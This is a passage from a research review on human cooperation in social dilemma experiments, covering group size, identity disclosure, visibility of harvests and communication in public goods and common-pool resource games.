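Uncertainty about the size of the pool, by contrast, leads people to take more. Kopelman and colleagues report that people tend to overestimate a pool when its size is uncertain. If people also overestimate the number of rivals when it is uncertain, they would ask for less. That would explain why the two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects, but it is a conjecture.

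### Paying harvesters to leave

If large groups cause overharvesting, a group might save its resource by paying some members to stop harvesting. Blount White (1994) tested this with participants who played corporations drawing on a limited water supply. Once the supply began to run dangerously low, half of the groups could buy out members. Each participant in these groups could name a price for giving up their access, and the others could contribute toward it.

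As Kopelman and colleagues recount, the water lasted no longer in the groups that could buy members out, and these groups consumed significantly more in later rounds. Many participants said afterwards that they had tried to take as much as possible and then get the others to buy them out. Blount White also suggested that those who paid felt they had bought the right to consume more. The groups were paying to reduce the number of harvesters, but the payments did not limit how much the remaining members could take.

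## Why does group size help cooperation in some games and hurt it in others?

Larger groups did slightly worse than small ones in some harvesting experiments and no differently in others, but they cooperated more in many public goods games. Much of this disagreement comes from the payoffs, because an experimenter who adds players also has to decide how much one person's cooperation is worth and how many people benefit from it.

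### What changes when players join

Suppose four people play a public goods game in which the experimenter multiplies the shared fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back from it, and so loses 0.6. If all four contribute a token, each receives 1.6 and is 0.6 better off than if no one had contributed.

With 40 players, the experimenter could keep the individual return at 0.4. Contributing a token still costs a player 0.6, but the fund now pays out 16 tokens for every one contributed, so each player gains 15 if everyone contributes a token. If the experimenter instead keeps the multiplier at 1.6, each player gains 0.6 from full cooperation, as before, but a contributor gets back only 0.04 of each token, and the cost of contributing it rises to 0.96.

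Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, call these two quantities gain and temptation. Gain is how much better off each person is when everyone cooperates than when nobody does. Temptation is what a person saves by not cooperating, whatever the others do. As the group grows, a fixed individual return increases gain but not temptation, while a fixed multiplier increases temptation but not gain.

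In some versions of the many-player prisoner's dilemma, the gain from full cooperation and the saving from defecting don't change with group size. For example, a player might pay 10 cents to create 30 cents, which the other players share. Each person gains 20 cents if everyone cooperates and saves 10 cents by defecting, in a group of any size. But players in larger groups depend on more people for the 30 cents, from one other person in a pair to ten in a group of 11.

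### Four players against forty

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested both kinds of game on people recruited online, each of whom played a single round. In the public goods game, players had 10 cents each and got back half a cent for every cent anyone contributed. Members of groups of four contributed 3.9 cents on average, compared with 6.9 cents in groups of 40. The share who contributed nothing fell from 48 to 21 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs just described, 41 percent cooperated in pairs and 26 percent in groups of 11. Both differences were statistically significant, though the evidence is weaker for the fall in the prisoner's dilemma than for the rise in the public goods game.

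Concern for others could explain the rise. Suppose a player multiplies other people's earnings by a prosocial weight between 0 and 1 before adding them to their own. In the public goods game with four players, contributing a cent costs the player half a cent and gives the others 1.5 cents in total, so it is worthwhile for anyone with a weight of at least 1/3. With 40 players, the others receive 19.5 cents in total, so a weight of 1/39 is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives up 10 cents always provides 30 cents in total to the others, so the required weight is 1/3 in both the pair and the group of 11.

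This kind of concern therefore predicts no change in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fell. A dislike of unequal earnings can explain that fall. Someone who defects on a cooperating partner earns 40 cents more than the partner, but a lone defector in a group of 11 earns only 13 cents more than each of the others, so defecting may feel less unfair in the larger group. In the public goods game, the gap is 10 cents at either size. Barcelo and Capraro found that a model based on these motives had to include both to predict both results. Their own model, in which players imagine how the game would go if they acted as a team, also predicted the direction of each result.

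The 40-player groups also had much more at stake. Full cooperation would have left each member with $2, compared with 20 cents in a group of four. People cooperated more in the larger groups, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of the higher stakes.

### Comparing both scalings

Wu and colleagues used both scalings in one experiment. They randomly assigned 820 people to groups of four, 20 or 40 for one round of a public goods game in which each player had 20 tokens.

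| Players | Held fixed | Gain per token | Cost of contributing a token | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (starting point) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 13.6 |
| 20 | Individual return | 7 | 0.60 | 14.1 |
| 40 | Individual return | 15 | 0.60 | 13.2 |
| 20 | Multiplier | 0.6 | 0.92 | 11.0 |
| 40 | Multiplier | 0.6 | 0.96 | 12.7 |

With a fixed individual return, group size made no significant difference, even though the gain from full cooperation rose 25-fold. This conflicts with Barcelo and Capraro's result. One possible reason is that Wu's groups of four already contributed 68 percent of their tokens, compared with 39 percent in the earlier experiment, so they had less room to improve. The stakes were also lower. Each token gave a 0.05 percent chance of winning $2, and full cooperation in a group of 40 was worth about 32 cents per person on average.

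With a fixed multiplier, groups of 20 contributed significantly less than groups of four. The average for groups of 40 fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. This is weak evidence that contributions recover as groups grow from 20 to 40, because the cost of contributing is nearly the same at both sizes. Together, the two larger sizes averaged about 11.9 tokens, clearly below the 13.6 in groups of four.

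A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, with 1,132 people and a fixed multiplier, gave a similar pattern. Across its three conditions combined, cooperation was 77 percent in groups of four, 69 percent in groups of 20 and 73 percent in groups of 40. One condition was anonymous, and in the other two players could punish each other or choose partners for a later task. In the anonymous condition alone, cooperation hardly differed between the three group sizes, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

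In the first experiment, members of the 20-player groups with a fixed multiplier expected the others to contribute 9.6 tokens on average, compared with 11.5 in groups of four. This could explain why they contributed less. However, participants stated their expectations after choosing their own contributions, and some may have been justifying that choice.

The size of the individual return may matter, as well as whether it stays fixed. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) describes public goods experiments by Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton with groups of four and eight. The larger groups contributed more when the individual return was low and less when it was high. A likely explanation is that most people already contribute when the return is high, so adding players mainly makes cooperation harder to keep up.

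Adding people to an already large group may change little. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) ran a public goods game with about 100 players and another with about 1,000, with one decision a day for two weeks. Contributions were multiplied by 10 in both. Average contributions were indistinguishable, and both declined slowly after the first few days. The payoffs would suggest this result, because a player's net loss from contributing a point rose only from 0.9 to 0.99 points. But the experiment had only one group of 1,000, so it could have missed a modest difference.

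### When extra cooperation stops helping

Outside the laboratory, the benefits of cooperation often level off as more people cooperate. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, studied this situation using a modified public goods game with 12 group sizes from three to 100. Cooperating cost 10 cents, and each of the first ten cooperators raised everyone's earnings by 5 cents. Any further cooperators added nothing.

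The cooperation rate rose by about 2 percentage points per extra player up to groups of 15, then fell by about 0.2 points per extra player. Capraro and Barcelo placed the turning point at 15 because cooperation peaked there in their data. Choosing the peak this way tends to exaggerate the slopes on both sides. A test for a smooth curve showed no significant effect.

Even if the later decline is real, it isn't necessarily a failure, because the eleventh person to cooperate loses 10 cents and helps nobody. A group of 100 earns the most when exactly ten members cooperate, so a cooperation rate of 10 percent would be ideal for that group but very poor for a group of ten.

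Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, looked for the same peak by having each person play in groups of several sizes. The benefits levelled off after ten cooperators for some participants and after 20 for others. The researchers found no peak in either case. Cooperation increased with group size, and the odds that a person cooperated were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of five. About half of the participants defected every time, and fewer than one in ten always cooperated.

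This design avoids comparing different people, but everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, with two weeks between rounds. If people simply became less cooperative over those months, the results would look the same. Participants learned nothing about one another's choices until the end, so disappointment with the others cannot have caused such a decline, but boredom could have. Of the 200 people recruited, only 107 made every decision, although those who dropped out had cooperated at about the same rate as those who stayed.

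### The same patience with more players

In repeated games, larger groups may cooperate less because cooperation requires more patience, as it does in the investment game. Martínez-Martínez and Normann removed this cause in a prisoner's dilemma with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could change their choice at any moment, and the game ended at a random time, after a minute on average.

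In one version, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. These four payoffs were the same at every group size, so the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation was always 0.5. For outcomes in between, a player's earnings depended on the proportion of the others who cooperated. Two other versions raised the lone defector's earnings or lowered the lone cooperator's, again equally at every group size.

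Cooperation still fell steadily, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, but larger groups did not, and groups of four or more rarely reached full cooperation. The data come from only three sessions with about 70 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Larger groups probably hurt cooperation in some games because players are less sure that everyone else will cooperate. Suppose each of the other players is 80 percent likely to start by cooperating, independently. In a pair, there is an 80 percent chance that the other player will cooperate at the start, but in a group of nine, the chance that all eight others will is 17 percent. Cooperation may be an equilibrium in both groups and still be much riskier in the larger one.

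*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, quantified this risk in a repeated dilemma. Players earned $20 each per round if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. A player who defected while everyone else cooperated earned an extra $9 in some sessions and an extra $1 in others. A player who cooperated while at least one other defected earned less than $11 by the same amount. Each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another.

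Starting to cooperate therefore costs $9 or $1 for certain. If all the others start too, and everyone stops as soon as anyone defects, it brings an extra $9 per round for an average of three more rounds, or $27. With n players, a temptation of X dollars and a probability p that each of the others starts by cooperating, it is worth trying if

pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ X/27.

The table gives the smallest p that satisfies this condition, along with how often people cooperated in the last five of 20 games.

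| Players | Temptation | Smallest p | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

Cooperation fell sharply as the group grew, whether the temptation was high or low. The model predicts later rounds fairly well, since pairs with a high temptation and groups of four with a low one needed the same confidence in each other and cooperated at similar rates. It predicts the first round less well, because people were more willing to try cooperating when they had little to lose.

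The rule that everyone must cooperate explains only part of the fall. In another condition, groups of four needed only two cooperators to succeed, yet players cooperated less than in pairs where both had to. Boczoń and colleagues attribute this to the problem of deciding who should cooperate and who may free-ride. They also changed the group size halfway through some sessions. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 18 to 60 percent. When pairs became groups of four, it stayed high at first but had fallen to 17 percent by the last game.

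In theory, larger groups can also make cooperation easier to sustain. In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) model a fixed population whose members join new, anonymous groups in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. If people who encounter defection respond by defecting in later groups, defection spreads through the population. When players are patient enough, the threat of this spread supports cooperation more easily in larger groups, plausibly because each defector there causes more people to start defecting at once.

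### What carries over to harvesting

A fishery of fixed size most resembles a public goods game with a fixed multiplier. Suppose players in the investment game have put 48 tokens into the resource. Each token there earns 6 more than it would outside, but lowers the combined return on the other tokens by about 12. A player who withdraws one gives up 6 and creates 12 for the group, a multiplier of 2. If everyone harvests equally, the player gets back an equal share of that 12, so the net loss from withdrawing the token is zero in a pair, 3 in a group of four, 4.5 in a group of eight and nearly 6 in a group of a hundred.

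The fishery's maximum rent stays at 324 however many people share it, so each player's share falls from 162 in a pair to about 3 in a group of a hundred. In a public goods game with a fixed multiplier, each player's gain from full cooperation doesn't shrink as the group grows. Experimenters can remove this difference by enlarging the resource in proportion to the group, as many harvesting experiments do.

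The individual return stays fixed only if one person's cooperation benefits each of the others just as much after newcomers arrive. This can happen with a flood wall, which protects every house behind it, but not with a fishery, where each fish left in the water can be caught only once. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, argue that this is the fundamental difference between public goods and common-pool resources, and that researchers often treat the two alike. They compared a public goods game and a common-pool game that had the same social optimum but different Nash equilibria. In each game, players began fairly close to the optimum and moved toward that game's equilibrium.

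The higher contributions in Barcelo and Capraro's groups of 40 are therefore a poor guide to large fisheries. The experiments with a fixed multiplier are more relevant, and they suggest that most of the decline in cooperation comes from adding the first few players. In the investment game example, the cost of withdrawing a token reaches half its eventual maximum with only four players. Cooperation also falls sharply between two players and four in the repeated dilemmas, although none of these games involved harvesting.

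Boczoń and colleagues' dilemma partly resembles the request game, where one excessive request can ruin the outcome for everyone. The proportional payoffs used by Martínez-Martínez and Normann are closer to the investment game, where one heavy harvester does only part of the damage. But harvesters usually choose how much to take, not just whether to cooperate. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level of cooperation with a slider, cooperation was much lower at most group sizes. Each extra player then reduced it by about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 5 when players had only two choices. The effect of group size may have been smaller because cooperation was already so low.

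People may also respond differently to maintaining a shared good than to providing one. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) compared the two tasks under identical incentives and found that when people had to refrain from taking, low cooperation was more common and participants were less inclined to match others' cooperation. Public goods experiments may therefore overestimate how much conditional cooperators would hold back from harvesting. The task may also change the effect of group size, since Brewer and Kramer found that telling people they were in a large group reduced their contributions but did not increase their harvests.

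## Does revealing the players' identities change what they do?

Revealing players' identities usually increases cooperation if their choices are revealed too. When choices stay secret, revealing identities has raised cooperation in some experiments, lowered it in one and made no clear difference in others. Almost all this evidence comes from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games.

Anonymity can hide who the other players are, what each player did, or which player did what. Suppose ten skippers who all know one another fish in one bay. The harbour office could post only the total catch, list the ten catches without names, or list each catch beside the skipper's name. The skippers can tell who overfished only from the list with names.

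Onymity, the opposite of anonymity, means players know who the others are. Observability means players can see each other's choices, whether or not they know each other's names. In a two-person game, players can usually work out their partner's choice from their own earnings, so telling them their partner's name also tells them who made that choice.

### Classmates in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2017), 154 students in Kunming, China, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Eighty played anonymously, and 74 saw each partner's name. Each student played everyone else in the session in turn, and after each round a pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another.

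Players could cooperate by spending 1 point to give their partner 2, defect by taking 1 point from their partner, or punish by spending 1 point to make their partner lose 4. Two cooperators earned 1 point each per round, and two defectors earned nothing. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator lost 2.

Even without names, selfish players could have sustained cooperation by threatening to defect permanently if their partner defected. A player who defected would have gained 2 points once, but then lost 1 point per round for an average of three more rounds. Players may have been more confident that their partner would cooperate when they knew their partner's name.

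Students who knew their partners' names cooperated significantly more and defected significantly less. The median payoff per round was 0.395 points with names and −0.319 without, so most anonymous players did worse than if everyone had defected. Punishment probably explains much of this loss, because a pair's combined earnings cannot be negative unless at least one of them punishes. Punishment also rarely restored cooperation. Anonymous players cooperated less than 10 percent of the time after being punished, and cooperation was the least common response even among players who knew each other's names.

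Wang and colleagues also ran two control trials using a prisoner's dilemma without punishment, one anonymous and one with names. The results were qualitatively similar, so the benefit of names did not depend on the option to punish. Punishment itself had not increased cooperation and may have reduced it.

The difference between the conditions is large, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than one in a million suggests. Students in the same session all played one another, so the main experiment had only three independent observations per condition, one for each session. A rank test on the session averages could not reach significance at the usual 5 percent level, even if every session with names did better than every anonymous one.

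The effect may also come from reputation outside the laboratory. The students who saw names were classmates, so someone who cheated a partner might see that person in class the following week. Defecting on a cooperator also gained only 2 points, worth 0.4 yuan, so even slight concern about a classmate's opinion could outweigh the gain. Wang and colleagues proposed testing a weaker form of onymity, in which people who have never met introduce themselves before playing.

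Revealing names may also help less in a shared pool than in a pair, because players can't retaliate against one overharvester by taking more without hurting everyone else. If players see only the total harvest, they can't tell who overharvested, even when they know the others' names.

### Known partners and secret contributions

Hoenow (2025), in *Disclosing Group Members’ Identities Reduces Cooperation*, reports the opposite result from a public goods game in rural Namibia. The 144 villagers played a single round in groups of four. Each had 10 coins, and the experimenters doubled all contributions and divided them equally within the group. Half the villagers sat with their three group members. The others could see 11 possible partners but never learned which three were theirs. Nobody could talk, and contributions stayed secret in both conditions, even from the experimenters.

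There is moderate evidence that villagers contributed less when they knew who their partners were. Those who knew contributed 3.3 coins on average, compared with 4.4 among those who did not. The p-value is 0.065 in a simple comparison and 0.05 in a model that allows for similarities within groups and villages. The gap was wider among the 114 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly, who contributed 2.9 coins when they knew their partners and 4.7 when they did not. But this restriction excludes 19 people from the condition with known partners and only 11 from the other, so the two conditions may no longer be fully comparable.

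Participants in both conditions expected their partners to give about 6 coins, so learning who their partners were did not make people more pessimistic. Each additional friend or relative in a known group was associated with higher contributions. People whose three partners were all friends or relatives gave about as much as people who were not told who their partners were, and the shortfall in known groups came mainly from those with fewer close ties.

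Hoenow offers several explanations but does not claim to have established any. People who didn't know who their partners were may have overestimated the chance of playing with friends or relatives, or contributed in case they were. If so, those with more friends and relatives among the 11 possible partners should have contributed more, but Hoenow found no clear pattern.

Another explanation is that anonymity made people think of themselves as members of the village and follow its norms, while seeing three particular people drew attention to differences in age, wealth or ethnicity. Hoenow's earlier working paper, *Cooperation and Anonymity*, relied on this idea, called the social identity model of deindividuation effects in psychology. The later paper adds that villagers compete for the land and forest they share, so a known partner may also be a rival. Unknown partners might also have felt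 like a larger group, making a contribution seem more valuable.

Disclosure could reduce contributions even without any of these processes, because it lets people decide whether to contribute based on who their partners are. Contributing a coin in this game costs the player half a coin and gives half a coin to each of the three others, so it is worthwhile if the prosocial weights the player gives the three partners add up to at least 1. Suppose the weight is 0.5 for a friend or relative and 0.1 for anyone else, and two thirds of the possible partners are friends or relatives. The expected total for three unknown partners is 1.1, so everyone contributes. Once people know their partners, they contribute only if at least two are friends or relatives, so the share of contributors falls to about 74 percent. If only a third of the possible partners were friends or relatives, disclosure would instead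 raise the share from zero to about 26 percent.

The Chinese and Namibian results could both hold in the same population, because the experiments changed different things. In the prisoner's dilemma, students who saw names could link a choice to a person and respond to it, both in the next round and after the session. The Namibian villagers played only one round and could never find out who had contributed what. Knowing their partners gave them a reason to favour some people over others, but no new way to earn a good reputation. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in country, game and group size.

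Other experiments that revealed identities but kept individual choices secret had mixed results. Hoenow describes a four-player prisoner's dilemma by Bohnet and Frey (1999), in which 240 students who had not met before cooperated more when they could identify their group members. Brosig and Weimann found no difference in a comparison with 20 students per condition. Butz and Harbring told players in a public goods game that they would meet their group afterwards and found no general effect. All three teams used students and deliberately avoided existing friendships, which were central to the Namibian experiment.

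### Photographs, amounts or both

To show whether revealing both players' identities and their actions works better than revealing either alone, an experiment must vary the two separately. Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, did so with students in groups of five. Each token a student kept earned that student 2 cents, and each token contributed earned all five members 1 cent each. Students played 40 rounds, changing groups every eight, and always saw their group's total contribution. Some also saw photographs of their group members, others saw a list of individual contributions, and others saw each member's contribution below that member's photograph.

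| What players saw besides the total | Average contribution | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Amounts | 27% | 46% | 10% |
| Photographs | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Amounts below photographs | 48% | 22% | 20% |

The last two columns give the share of all choices. Showing only the amounts lowered the average contribution by about 3 percentage points and showing only photographs raised it by 9, but neither change was statistically significant. Showing both raised it by 18 points. Photographs roughly halved how often players gave nothing, whether or not the amounts were visible, but only showing both clearly increased how often they gave everything.

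Photographs alone had no significant effect, but this is only weak evidence that they do nothing. Only 20 students played without photographs or amounts, all in a single session, so a real increase of 9 points could easily have failed to reach significance. The extra benefit of linking amounts to photographs had disappeared by the last round with each group.

Two further treatments suggest that students wanted credit for giving. In one, they could choose between two funds with identical payoffs. The screen showed each person's contributions to the first fund beside their photograph but only the total for the second. Students put 53 percent of their tokens into the first fund and 3 percent into the second. In the other treatment, the screen showed only whether each person had given 0 to 14 tokens or 15 to 20. The share of contributions that were exactly 15 tokens rose from 12 to 32 percent.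 Someone who cared only about the group's earnings would have had no reason to give exactly 15.

Knowing that others will see their contributions can lead people to give more, even if nobody has a chance to respond. In *An Experimental Investigation of Social Norms*, Rege and Telle (2001) had groups of ten students in Oslo play one round of a public goods game with cash in sealed envelopes. In some sessions, students opened their envelopes in front of the group, counted the money and wrote the amount on a blackboard. In others, an experimenter mixed the envelopes before opening them.

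Average contributions were 68 percent of the maximum when students had to reveal them and 34 percent when they did not. When the instructions used the words "community" and "free-riders", the figures were 77 and 55 percent. The published version, *The impact of social approval and framing on cooperation* (Rege and Telle, 2004), also reports that revealing identities and contributions had a significant effect. Everyone sealed their envelope before hearing any amounts, so copying or punishing others during the game cannot explain the increase. Most of the students were strangers, and they left individually.

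In Oslo, students sat in the same room and could see one another in every condition. The experiment therefore shows the effect of linking people to their contributions, not of revealing who is in the group. Rege and Telle also varied the wording of the instructions.

### A number can work as well as a face

Players may only need to know what each person did, not who that person is. Guo (2023), in *Doing Good in the Digital World*, tested this with 308 people, mostly students, at a laboratory at Columbia University. They played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 32 rounds. Each person appeared on the others' screens as a random number, a cartoon avatar they had designed, or a photograph. The screen either showed each contribution with the contributor's identifier or listed the contributions separately, from largest to smallest.

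| Identifier | Amounts listed separately | Amounts linked to identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 69% | 77% |
| Avatar | 54% | 79% |
| Photograph | 70% | 79% |

Players with no identifiers who saw only the group total contributed 47 percent on average. Contributions were significantly higher in every other condition except the one with avatars and separate amounts. When Guo pooled the results for the three identifiers, linking amounts to them raised contributions significantly, but contributions were no higher with photographs than with random numbers.

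Guo expected photographs linked to amounts to produce the highest contributions if students feared punishment after the session, because only then could others recognize a free-rider outside the laboratory. The results did not support this. A player's number still lets others see that the same person gave nothing in several rounds. Showing what each player gives without revealing who they are can therefore be enough to encourage contributions, at least among students in a laboratory. The classmates in Kunming had more reason to worry about meeting a partner again, so their reputation outside the game may still have mattered to them.

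Guo's experiment had no condition with photographs but secret contributions, so it provides little evidence about the effect of identity alone. An unlinked list of amounts increased contributions in two of Guo's three conditions, but a similar list did not in Andreoni and Petrie's experiment. Guo suggests that having any identifier makes the difference. The results may also differ because Guo's groups stayed together for 32 rounds instead of eight. Neither experiment compared the same list with and without identifiers.

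Seeing other players may also have little effect if they cannot see you. Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game*, recruited 759 people in Brazil for an online public goods game with imaginary money. In each round, participants played with three new partners, whose choices the researchers had programmed in advance. Participants cooperated 48 percent of the time with no information about their partners, 45 percent when they saw faces and 49 percent when they saw names. These differences were not significant.

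In some conditions, participants also saw how often their three partners had supposedly cooperated before. A record of free-riding significantly reduced cooperation when shown alone but not when shown with faces. Sampaio and colleagues concluded that faces softened the effect of a bad reputation. However, they compared each condition with the control group, not the two conditions with each other, and the difference between the two estimates is small relative to their uncertainty.

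Identification may also matter less when each player is a group, such as a company or a fishing cooperative. Christens, Dannenberg and Sachs tested this in *Identification of individuals and groups in a public goods experiment* (2019). Revealing identities increased cooperation among individuals, but when groups made the decisions, the effect was small and temporary, whether their members talked face to face or by computer chat.

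### Two people sharing a pool

Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *Averting depletion in a two-player common pool resource game*, ran the only experiment described here that tested identity in a common-pool game. They paired 116 participants to harvest from a pool of 100 units. In each round, both players wrote down how much they wanted without conferring. If together they took no more than half of the pool, it returned to its level at the start of the round. Otherwise, only what remained carried over to the next round. The researchers put 60 people in the same room as their partner and 56 in separate rooms.

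Players in separate rooms took 21 percent more per round than players who could see each other, a statistically significant difference. In both conditions, players could work out how much their partner had taken if the pool shrank, so separating them did not change what they could learn about each other's harvests.

Bonfrisco and colleagues also report that players in the same room made 3.3 times as many cooperative choices, defined as taking no more than a quarter of the pool. That figure greatly overstates the typical difference. In their model, the effect of the room depends on a questionnaire score for how connected a person feels to nature, and the figure applies to a score of zero, although the lowest possible score is 1. At the average score of 3.3, the model implies about 1.2 times as many. Pairs who preserved their pool also played more rounds, which gave them more chances to cooperate.

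The researcher sat in the room with the pairs who could see each other but spoke to the separated players by walkie-talkie. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from the researcher's presence rather than the partner's. The players' rewards also did not depend on how much they harvested, so the experiment doesn't show whether visibility would restrain players when they gain from overharvesting.

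None of the experiments described here tested the effect of revealing identities in a common-pool game with three or more players. A result from a two-player game may not carry over, because each player knows that the other took anything missing from the pool. If eight players learn only the total harvest, they cannot tell who took too much, even when they can see each other. Seeing each other could still change how much they care about one another. A direct test would have groups of eight play the investment game with and without names, and with secret or visible harvests, using some groups of friends and some of strangers.

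Such a test would also help to explain the effect of group size. Hoenow points out that people probably feel more anonymous in larger groups, where others pay less attention to any one person. If a fishery with fifty boats is in worse condition than one with five, the cause could be the number of boats, the fact that the skippers don't know one another, or both.

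## What happens when harvests are visible and harvesters can talk?

In the review of 123 experiments, all 24 studies that let harvesters talk to each other found a benefit. Showing people one another's harvests has less consistent effects. It can make overharvesting worse among people who can't talk, but it may help groups that can talk keep their agreements.

### How visible harvests can backfire

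People who overharvest in full view risk disapproval, so some of them hold back. Visibility also lets cooperative players set an example. But conditional cooperators restrain themselves only if they expect others to do the same, and when they can see each harvest, they quickly find out who is taking more.

Players may also copy whoever earns the most. Suppose all eight players in the investment game put in the equilibrium amount of 8 tokens, which gives each a rent of 16. If one player switches to 10, that player's rent falls to 15 and everyone else's falls to 12, so the player who switched now earns the most despite having lost rent. If all the others copy the switch, each player's rent falls to −20. Larger harvests earn more than smaller ones when the total is below 72 tokens, and less when it is above 72. Copying the top earner therefore moves the group toward Gordon's open-access point,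 where rent is zero.

Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined results from 71 studies of public goods games and 18 studies of oligopoly games, in which a few competing firms choose prices or quantities. None of the studies used common-pool games or let players talk. In the public goods games, showing each member's contribution raised contributions by about 6 percentage points, while showing each member's earnings lowered them by about 12. Across all the data, these effects were significant only after Fiala and Suetens adjusted for how much players got back from each token they contributed.

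The oligopoly games are closer to harvesting, since firms that choose quantities face the same mathematics as players in the investment game. On a scale where 0 is the selfish equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome for the firms, groups whose members saw one another's earnings averaged −0.53, while other groups averaged 0. Players who saw earnings therefore competed harder than selfish players would in equilibrium, as the copying argument predicts.

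### Harvesters with unequal limits

Brent, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation, observability and cooperation in a social dilemma with heterogeneous populations*, tested visibility in a common-pool game. In Lyon, 144 people, mostly students, played 18 rounds in groups of four. In each group, the two members who had done better on an earlier encoding task could harvest up to 20 units per round, and the other two up to 10. In some groups, members saw everyone's harvest and earnings after each round, identified by number instead of name. In others, members saw only their own earnings.

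A player who harvested x units earned 8.9x − 0.2x² points, minus 1 point for every unit that anyone in the group harvested. A selfish player with the higher limit would therefore take 19.75 units, although 12.25 would be best for the group. Unlike in the investment game, this selfish choice doesn't depend on what the others take, and each unit does equal damage to everyone. In these respects the game resembles a public goods game.

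Some groups also paid a tax of 3 points, either on every unit or only on units above 12. The experimenters divided the revenue equally among the four members. The table shows the average harvest of players with the higher limit.

| Tax | Harvests hidden | Harvests visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| On every unit | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| On units above 12 | 14.4 | 14.3 |

Without a tax, players with the higher limit took significantly more when others could see their harvests. When harvests were hidden, they took about 1.8 units less than the selfish choice, and visibility closed three quarters of that gap. Players with the lower limit took nearly all they could in every condition. Without a tax, they earned 11.8 points per round when harvests were hidden and 9.9 when harvests were visible, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

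Groups with visible harvests already took more in the first round, before anyone had seen what the others did, so copying cannot have caused the initial difference. Brent and colleagues suggest that some players harvested heavily to signal that this was acceptable. Players with the higher limit may also have felt entitled to use it because they had earned it. By the last round, groups with hidden harvests took just as much. Each condition had only six groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In an additional session, showing a photograph of whoever had harvested most had no significant effect.

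Visibility made no significant difference under either tax. A player who pays 3 points of tax per unit gets a quarter of it back when the group shares the revenue, so the net tax is 2.25 points. At that rate, a selfish player with the higher limit would harvest 14.1 units, very close to what these players took. Brent and colleagues predicted 12.3, but their calculation leaves out the refund. Since the taxed players behaved much as selfish players would, there was little voluntary restraint for visibility to remove. Taxed groups still earned 96 to 98 percent of the maximum, compared with 82 to 86 percent without a tax. The later version of the paper, *Taxation, redistribution and observability in social dilemmas*, also concludes that visibility encouraged free-riding only when there was no tax.

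### Telling harvesters about the stock

A fisheries agency can announce that a stock is declining without revealing what any one boat caught, so the announcement doesn't give anyone a particular person to copy or blame. This kind of feedback has a better record than showing individual harvests. In the review of 123 experiments, eight of ten studies found that telling players how heavily the group was using the resource reduced harvests.

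In several of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance whether to tell players that they were overusing the resource, regardless of how much they took. Otherwise, the groups that harvested most would have received the most warnings, which could have made the warnings appear to increase harvesting. But this design can't show whether a real group would act on the warnings in time to save its stock.

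How well warnings work also depends on what people think they can achieve. Vasi and Macy (2003) found that messages about a crisis reduced harvests only if players were also assured that their own restraint mattered. Joireman and colleagues (2009) found that warnings of an immediate crisis worked better than warnings of a possible future one, and that repeated warnings lost their effect. In an experiment by Parks and colleagues (2017), a warning made people rush to harvest before the resource ran out.

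### Who responds to being seen?

Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, reviewed 135 papers and found that people generally cooperate more when others can trace their behaviour. The increase was larger when cooperating was costly and brought no personal gain, probably because people can then use cooperation to show that they are generous. It was also larger among people who worry about their image or have little trust in others. People with high trust cooperated about as much whether or not others could see them.

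These conditions may not hold for harvesting. In 72 of the papers, researchers measured cooperation by how much people paid into a shared fund, and in only 11 by how much they took from a pool. Only 17 papers dealt with anonymity, and Pedrazzini and colleagues cite one or two studies for each condition. Their finding about trust also poses a practical problem, because distrustful people may take less when others are watching but more when they see someone else overharvest.

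### Why talk helps

In the request game, even selfish players can benefit from talking, because nobody gains by breaking an agreement to split the pool equally. In the investment game, a player can earn more by breaking an agreement to harvest the efficient amount, and nothing forces anyone to keep their word.

The count of 24 favourable studies doesn't show how large the benefit is, and some research teams contributed several of the studies. Even so, such a consistent result would be very unlikely if talking had no effect. Players talk to set limits on individual harvests or divide up the resource, to promise restraint, and to criticize those who break the rules. Talking may also make the other players feel less like strangers. Pedrazzini and colleagues report that even conversation about unrelated topics increased cooperation, although talking about the task worked better.

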